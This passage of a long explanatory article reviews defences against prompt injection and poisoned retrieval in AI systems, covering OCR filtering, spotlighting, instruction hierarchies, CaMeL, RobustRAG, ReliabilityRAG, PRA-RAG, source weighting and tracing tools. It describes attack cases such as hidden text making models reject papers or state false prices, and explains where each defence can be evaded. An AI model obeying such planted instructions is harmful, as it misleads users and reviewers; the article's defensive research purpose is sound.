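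The second detector also did badly on some hiding methods it hadn't been trained on. On one, which spelled out the message in initial letters, it did worse than guessing at telling a poisoned file from its harmless counterpart. Its designers don't claim that it works on real-world PDFs or against attackers who adapt to it.

A simpler approach is to discard the extracted text and give the model only what OCR can read from an image of the page. Keuper found that ChatGPT and two common extraction setups passed white and tiny text on to the model, while Google's Gemini service and an OCR tool working from images did not. Leaving out the hidden text protected Gemini users even though the underlying model was easy to steer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every paper when Keuper's hostile sentence reached it as text.

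Bush and Gray write that OCR can read white text too, which seems to contradict Keuper, but both can be right. Murray found that OCR software sometimes reads text with too little contrast for a person to see, and had to blur low-contrast areas to prevent this. Reading every page as an image also takes more computing than copying out the text, and it introduces errors in tables and formulas.

The Connecticut court arrived at much the same remedy by accident. Spader's only sanction was to make Elliott file on paper, and white text disappears when a document is printed and scanned. Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes the sanction as preventing future attacks. Elliott told 404 Media that pale grey text might still show up in a scan, and Murray's finding suggests this is possible.

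None of this helps against an instruction in plain view, such as the sixth one on Saxton's page.

### Labelling text and ranking instructions

Builders can also tell the model which parts of its input came from outside. The simplest way is to put markers around the retrieved text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. But an attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it into the page, then add instructions that appear to come from the builder. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) therefore tried marking the text throughout, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character, so that no part of it could be mistaken for the builder's words. In their tests on OpenAI's models of the time, this method, which they call spotlighting, cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%. It adds little overhead, only some extra characters in the input.

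Labels work better if the model is trained to follow them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the builder's rules outrank the user's requests and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. The training examples include documents with commands that conflict with the user's request, and the model learns to answer as if those commands weren't there.

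This kind of training may explain why GPT-5.4 was so much harder to steer than GPT-4o mini in the peer-review experiment, though Li and colleagues didn't test the cause. One weakness is that it depends on identifying the source of each piece of text. When a reviewer pastes a whole paper into a chat window, the author's hidden instruction appears as part of the reviewer's own message. Another is that some documents, such as software manuals, contain instructions the user wants followed.

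Attackers who keep rewording their text until it gets through have defeated many filters and trained defences of these kinds.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Saxton was pleased that the model ignored the instructions but doesn't rely on it doing so, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". In Saxton's system, only one part may read web pages, and it has no tools that change anything. If any other part does read a page, a small program outside the model blocks that part from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the task. The program runs before every action, which slows the agent slightly. The larger drawback is that the agent is less useful, since it can't read a booking page and then make the booking.

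*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that allows more. CaMeL splits the work between two models and ordinary software. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the price of the bin subscription on the council's website and email it to their sister.

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: open the page, find the price, look up the sister's address, send the email.
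2. A second model reads the page. It has no tools and can only fill in the blank where the price should go.
3. The software runs the program step by step and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks that record against a set of rules. One rule might be that nothing from a web page may decide who receives an email.

An instruction on the page to email the configuration files would fail, however persuasive it was, because the program has no step that sends them and the model that reads the instruction can't add one.

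The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection, and a typical task used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL suits tasks that can be planned in advance. If the user says "do whatever the council's letter asks", the plan depends on the letter, and the system must refuse or ask the user to approve each step. People who get many approval requests may stop reading them.

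### A wrong price in plain view

The guarantees cover what the agent does, but not whether its answer is true. One of the instructions that reached Saxton's model was to tell the user that the subscription was free. Obeying it would have needed no tool, so Saxton's blocking program could not have stopped it, and only the model's judgement kept the false price out of the answer. CaMeL has the same gap, because the model that reads the page could fill in the blank with "free".

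Authors can also get better AI reviews without hidden instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study in which rewriting papers, without changing their science, raised their AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers about experiments that had never taken place. Those papers contained no hidden command for a detector to find, and the false results were in the text the reviewers were supposed to read.

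Suppose someone with access to the council's real website changes £52 to £25. The picture of the page still matches the extracted text. Spotlighting correctly marks the price as information, and the instruction hierarchy has no command to overrule. CaMeL carries out its plan exactly and emails the sister the wrong price.

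## Defences that weigh and cross-check retrieved sources

A system can catch a false price on a council's own page only by comparing it with something else, such as other pages, the source's past record or an earlier version of the page. Researchers have tested several defences that compare pages with one another. They have done much less testing of defences that compare a page with its earlier versions, although these may suit official sources better.

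### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so one false passage can affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately using each passage alone, and the system then combines the answers. A false passage can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it.

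When a question has fixed options, the system can simply take a vote. The true answer is then certain to win if

its lead among the clean passages > the number of poisoned passages

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about Alder Bridge, the fictional bridge that opened in 1932, and an attacker has planted one of them. Of the nine clean passages, six give 1932, one gives 1931 by mistake and two don't mention a date. The true year leads by five votes and the attacker controls only one, so nothing they write can change the result, even if they know exactly how the defence works.

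If the attacker has planted six of the ten passages and all four clean ones give 1932, the true year's lead among the clean passages is only four, so 1947 wins by six votes to four. Clean passages that don't mention the date help the attacker. If only three clean passages gave the year, three planted ones would be enough for a tie.

Most questions don't come with fixed options, so the system has to recognise "1932" and "It opened in 1932" as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG does this by keeping only the keywords that enough of the separate answers share, then asking the model to answer from those words alone. In the team's settings for short answers, a word had to appear in at least a fifth of the answers, but never in more than three. If all ten passages produce an answer, a false year needs two planted passages to survive. If five or fewer do, one is enough. The model receives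 the surviving words in alphabetical order without their counts, so it can't distinguish a year that appeared in two answers from one that appeared in eight.

In tests with one poisoned passage in ten, RobustRAG using Mistral-7B, a small open model, could guarantee a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news, whatever the attacker wrote. For news questions that needed short written answers, the keyword version could guarantee only 38%. It did better against an actual attack, PoisonedRAG, answering 72% of these questions correctly. It gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time, while the undefended system did so 80% of the time. With five poisoned passages in ten, RobustRAG could not guarantee any correct answers.

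Calculating the guarantee requires knowing the clean passages and the right answer. A developer can do this for test questions, but an operator can't tell whether the guarantee covers a particular live answer.

Without an attack, RobustRAG lost little accuracy on short answers, at most seven percentage points in the reported results. The loss was larger for short biographies. With Llama 2, the keyword version lowered their quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100, because a list of keywords loses most of what a biography needs. Answering from each passage separately also fails when no single passage contains enough information. For example, to work out whether Alder Bridge was open when a particular mayor died, the model needs one passage about the bridge and another about the mayor.

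### Finding the largest group that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, kept the separate answers but used them to choose which passages the model should read:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system drops any passage that doesn't answer the question.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
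3. The system finds the largest group of passages with no contradictions between them. If two groups tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results.
4. The main model reads the full passages in that group and writes the final answer.

If the smaller model made no mistakes, this would remove every planted passage as long as fewer than half of the passages were planted and the clean ones agreed with each other. In simulations where the model missed 20% to 40% of the contradictions between clean and planted passages, the defence still nearly always worked when up to about three in ten passages were planted.

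The table gives results for GPT-4o mini with ten passages. Each cell shows the score with no attack, then with one false passage ranked first, then with one ranked last. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the third shows a quality score out of 100.

| System | News questions | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 / 45 / 55 | 66.6 / 58.6 / 63.6 | 81.0 / 75.2 / 72.9 |
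| RobustRAG | 71 / 67 / 68 | 60.4 / 58.0 / 58.8 | 61.2 / 60.9 / 64.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66.0 / 64.2 / 65.8 | 80.1 / 79.3 / 79.9 |

RobustRAG was clearly useful for the news questions. On the other two tasks, the undefended system scored higher even under attack, so the defence lowered scores more than the false passage did. ReliabilityRAG avoided most of that loss. In a test with Mistral-7B, it added less than half a second to the typical time per question, which rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

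For larger sets of passages, the team built a version that repeatedly draws two passages at random, answers from each pair and looks for contradictions among those answers. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn. With 50 passages, the first gets about 10% of the weight and the last about 0.06%. This weighting made the defence very good at ignoring attacks from low-ranked pages, but worse at resisting attacks from top-ranked ones. When the planted passage contained an instruction to give a wrong answer, the attack succeeded about 1% of the time if the passage was ranked last and 22% if it was ranked first. RobustRAG did better against attacks from first place.

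Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making top rankings hard to reach. This argument is reasonable for a spammer's new website, but a scammer who puts a file on a university's site may also rank highly, and weighting sources by rank would then help the scammer.

### A 2026 successor

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of passages instead of single ones. The system retrieves eight passages, forms every possible group of three, and represents each group by its embeddings. It then looks for the group at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of the groups, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's embeddings.

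Eight passages form 56 groups of three. One poisoned passage leaves 35 groups clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. With eight passages, the mathematical guarantee therefore covers only one poisoned passage. The guarantee also limits how far the average can move in meaning, but it doesn't ensure a correct answer, because changing 1932 to 1947 may hardly move an embedding.

In tests with about a fifth of the passages poisoned, PRA-RAG was very good at blocking the attacker's answer, but its accuracy was less consistent. The table compares it with RobustRAG under the PoisonedRAG attack, showing first the share of answers that were correct and then the share that matched the attacker's.

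| Model and defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 66 / 9% | 56 / 24% | 66 / 12% |
| Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG | 62 / 1% | 37 / 3% | 63 / 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 40 / 8% | 31 / 10% | 40 / 7% |
| Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG | 49 / 1% | 49 / 0% | 68 / 1% |

The paper says PRA-RAG "consistently achieves the best overall performance", but with Mistral-7B it answered fewer questions correctly than RobustRAG on all three sets. A hospital might accept fewer correct answers in return for fewer planted ones, provided the other wrong answers were harmless.

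The team reports that PRA-RAG takes about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG about 27. The RobustRAG paper reports less than two seconds for short answers, so the timings depend heavily on the set-up, and a builder should measure them again.

All three teams relied mainly on benchmarks of short factual questions. Chen and colleagues, who designed the MIRAGE attack, argue that such benchmarks don't reflect the long, dense documents used in working systems. A long medical document can be almost entirely accurate but give one wrong dose. A defence that can only accept or reject whole documents will either keep the error or discard the accurate information along with it.

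### Giving reliable sources more votes

Counting every passage equally ignores that some publishers are usually right. A builder can instead give more weight to reliable sources, either setting the weights by hand or estimating them from the sources' answers.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set a weight for each type of source by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user-generated content. The retriever multiplies each document's similarity to the question by the weight of its source. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%.

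Weighting sources by category did little against planted documents. Across ten questions, false documents took up 16 of the 50 top places without the weights and 14 with them. On two questions, more false documents reached the top places with the weights than without. This should have been an easy test, because every false document was correctly labelled as belonging to a low-weight category. The researchers acknowledge that a false label would avoid the penalty altogether.

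A false file on a government site doesn't need a false label to outrank an accurate blog post. If the file's similarity to the question is 0.6, it scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while even a perfectly matching blog post would score only 0.50.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimated the weights without human fact-checkers. Their system puts a set of test questions to each source separately and takes a vote on each question, with every source starting at a weight of 1. It then scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers, leaving out questions the source didn't cover. The score becomes a new weight:

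weight = number of sources × estimated accuracy − 1

The system repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stabilise. With four sources, one that agrees with the winning answers 25% of the time gets a weight of zero, and one that agrees less often counts against the answers it supports.

The next table applies this formula to the price of the council's bin subscription, which is really £52. On an ordinary day, three community websites still show last year's price of £48. On the day of the attack, all three show £52, but someone has changed the price on the council's page to £25.

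| Source | Estimated accuracy | Weight | Ordinary day | Day of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 90% | 2.6 | £52 | £25 |
| Community site A | 45% | 0.8 | £48 | £52 |
| Community site B | 45% | 0.8 | £48 | £52 |
| Community site C | 45% | 0.8 | £48 | £52 |
| Weighted result | | | £52 wins, 2.6 to 2.4 | £25 wins, 2.6 to 2.4 |

An unweighted vote among the sources would give the wrong answer on the first day and the right one on the second. The council's source carries more weight because it has been accurate for years, but an attacker who compromises it can exploit that weight within one evening.

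Hwang and colleagues report that their method consistently beat plain voting and RobustRAG when sources differed in reliability. But the hostile sources in their harshest test gave false information 90% of the time, which is easy to notice. A compromised official site may be right about everything except one phone number. If the method estimates reliability from 200 questions, the site's score falls from 100% to 99.5% when one of them is about that number, and stays at 100% when none is.

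Reliability scores therefore work better against careless publishers than against attackers. Scoring sources by subject would help a little, because a university's good record on chemistry would not count towards its score on airline phone numbers, where it has no record.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

Some attacks will get through, and an operator then needs to find the false text among what may be millions of passages. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this called RAGOrigin. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer, which in the paper's example is that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI.

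The tool ranks the stored passages by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into batches of the size the system normally gives its model. It then asks the model the question again, using one batch at a time. The top batch will probably reproduce the wrong answer, and later batches may too if the attacker planted many passages. Once enough batches have produced a different answer, the tool stops and treats every passage it has checked as suspect.

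It then scores each suspect passage on how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the reported answer. A clustering method separates the high-scoring passages from the rest, so the operator doesn't need to know how many passages the attacker planted.

The team tested the tool on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks, including three they designed to evade it. They report that it identified the poisoned texts accurately and cost little to run. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can work with a commercial model. Unlike voting, it doesn't depend on clean passages outnumbering planted ones.

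A changed digit in a genuine page may be harder to trace than the passages planted in these attacks. Attackers usually write those passages to match the question unusually well, and two of the three scores measure that match. Changing the price on the council's page doesn't affect how well it matches a question about bins, so only the third score, which measures the page's influence on the answer, would reveal the change.

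Tracing a wrong answer to the passage that caused it begins only after someone has recognised the error and reported it. The operator can then remove the passage from the collection, correct any stored answers that used it and warn other users who received them. This does not recover money that a user has already paid to a scammer. The public page also stays wrong until its owner fixes it, and the system will collect the falsehood again on its next visit unless the operator blocks it.

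The team assumes that users report wrong answers honestly, though it also tested the tool with some noisy feedback. An attacker could report a true answer as false, and a system that automatically deleted the passages traced to that answer would then remove good evidence. Someone should check whether the answer is actually false before any passages are deleted.

### What a page's history can show

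Provenance records can provide some information that other pages can't. A digital signature shows which key holder signed a text, and an edit history shows who changed a sentence and when. The age of a page shows how long other people have had to notice a mistake.

None of these checks shows that a statement is true. If a council employee types £25 by accident, the page is still correctly signed. A source's age is useful only if somebody has been reading it critically. The bixonimania preprint stayed online for 23 months, and some of the invented history on Chinese Wikipedia lasted for years.

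The dozens of PDFs on the University of Michigan's drive were less than a day old, so even a simple rule about new files would have flagged them. That rule would miss an edit to a ten-year-old page, because the system would need to check the age of the sentence rather than the page.

Xiang and colleagues left search rank and timestamps out of RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate them. This is a good reason to ignore the date printed on a page, since whoever writes the page also writes the date. An operator's own saved copies are much harder to fake. If the system visited the council's page every night and found £52 for eleven months, an attacker can't change that record by editing the page. However, the record goes back only to when the operator began saving copies, and it misses any change made and reversed between visits.

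None of the defences described so far uses edit histories. The best evidence for doing so comes from English Wikipedia, where waiting a day before using new edits would catch most of the vandalism that editors revert. Most council websites have no volunteers watching for bad edits, so waiting a day there may achieve much less.

### When only one official page has the answer

Suppose the council is the only body that publishes its bin price. The system retrieves ten passages, and only one gives the price, which an attacker has changed to £25. RobustRAG's keyword version lets the false price through because a keyword must appear in more than a fifth of the answers, and this one appears in the only answer. ReliabilityRAG drops the nine passages with no answer and keeps the false one. Reliability weighting doesn't help either, since there is no other price to weigh against the council's.

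Requiring a second source would block the true price as well as the false one. If one resident asks every day for a year and the page is false on one of those days, the rule withholds 364 correct answers to prevent one wrong one. That isn't worthwhile for the price of a bin subscription, but it could be for the dose of a dangerous drug.

Tracing would lead to the council's page immediately, but deleting that page would leave the system with no answer. The operator would do better to restore an earlier version, if they had saved one.

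The page's history is the most useful evidence here. The recent change is a reason for the system not to state the new price with full confidence, although the history can't show whether the council or an intruder made it. The answer could say that the page now gives £25, that it gave £52 until yesterday, and that the resident should check before paying. For a payment or a medical decision, the system could withhold the answer until a person has confirmed the figure by phone, using a number saved before the page changed.

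### When copies look like independent confirmation

Voting depends on sources making errors independently. Suppose a scammer posts the same false support number for an airline on six sites, and the system retrieves all six along with two genuine pages that give the real number. The false number wins by six votes to two. ReliabilityRAG has the same problem, because the six copies form the largest group of sources that don't contradict each other. It favours higher-ranked pages only when groups tie in size.

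Estimating reliability from agreement can increase the influence of sources that copy one another. Suppose three of a system's five sources do this and disagree with the two honest ones on half of the test questions. All five start with equal weights, so the copies win every disagreement by three votes to two. They match the winning answer 100% of the time and get a weight of 4 each. The honest sources match it 50% of the time and get 1.5 each. In the next round, the copies outvote the honest sources by 12 to 3.

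The remedy is to count origins instead of pages. If the system recognises the six scam pages as one text, it chooses the genuine number by two votes to one. It should count honest copies the same way, so 40 newspapers printing one news agency's report count as one source.

Copied pages are hard to detect when a model has reworded them, as in the PoisonedRAG tests. A shared number doesn't prove copying, because independent pages would also agree on the correct number. Better clues are long runs of shared words, links to a common source, or several pages that appeared within hours of one another, though a careful attacker can avoid all three.

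Tracing handles copies of a false number better than voting does, because it continues down the ranking of retrieved sources for as long as batches of them produce that number. Signatures help little, since six different sites can each sign the same false claim.

### When the newest page is right

Suppose the council really does raise the price from £52 to £58 and updates its page, while six older pages still list £52. A plain vote rejects the correct price by six to one, and ReliabilityRAG discards the council's page because it contradicts the majority.

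Even with reliability weighting, the council's price may lose. If four community sites repeat the old price instead of three, the formula gives the council a weight of 3.5 and each site 1.25, so the old price wins by 5 to 3.5.

A stronger preference for new information would fix this but make false-update attacks more effective. Lu and colleagues left testing defences against their version of the attack to future work. Tan and colleagues tested PRA-RAG against an earlier version and report that the attack succeeded in no more than 6% of cases on any combination of model and question set. This is a good result, but a system that follows the majority would also tend to reject true updates, and their attack tests don't measure how often that happens. A fair test would pair every false update with a true one and count how often the system accepts the false one or rejects the true one.

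Dates can show that the disagreement is weaker than it looks. Six pages written before the price increase couldn't have mentioned it, so they are evidence only of the old price. The system should give more weight to pages published after the supposed change.

An AI system can also look for other records that a real change would leave. A council that raises a price will usually have a committee decision, a budget table or a public notice. An attacker who got into the website through the bins page may not be able to alter the committee's minutes. Finding such a record would be good evidence that the update is real, but its absence doesn't prove an attack, because councils can be slow to publish.

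A resident who remembers paying £52 may report the correct answer, £58, as wrong. The tracing tool would then accurately identify the council's page as the source of that answer.

### An order of checks for a system with an allowlist

A builder who uses an allowlist still has to deal with false text at approved addresses. The following order starts with the checks that take the least effort and groups copies before counting how many sources support a claim. It assumes that other controls prevent the system from following commands in retrieved text.

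1. **Approve sources by subject and section.** A gambling regulator can be an approved source on gambling licences without being one on airline phone numbers, and a university's public upload folder needn't be approved for anything. This is reasoned from the support scams, and nobody has measured its effect.
2. **Save each page and compare it with the last copy.** The system should record when a sentence first appeared and flag changes to prices, doses, phone numbers and payment details. It can keep using the old version for a day, or show both versions if the change may be urgent. The Wikipedia data support a one-day wait for Wikipedia. For other sites, it is a reasonable guess.
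3. **Group passages that share an origin.** Removing exact copies is easy, but tests show that it doesn't stop reworded ones. Using shared links and publication times to find the rest is untested as a defence.
4. **Answer from each passage separately and look for contradictions.** This is the best-tested step, though mostly on short questions with few poisoned passages. ReliabilityRAG is the better starting point for long answers. A builder should use search rank or a reliability score only to break ties, so that one compromised source can't outvote several independent ones.
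5. **Choose a response that fits the disagreement.** If several origins agree, the system can answer normally. If there is only one origin, it should name the source and say when the statement last changed. If a new page contradicts older ones, it should look for a separate record of the change. When a mistake could cost someone their savings or their health, a person should confirm the answer. These rules follow from the three hard cases, and no study cited here tests them together.
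6. **Keep a record of the passages behind every answer.** Tracing tools have done well in laboratory tests, but they need the question, the wrong answer and the collection as it stood at the time. A person should check the traced passage and its history before removing it. The same record shows who else received the answer, so the operator can send them a correction.

The builder should test the whole sequence with true updates as well as planted claims. Otherwise, a system that never accepts a new price will look like the safest one.
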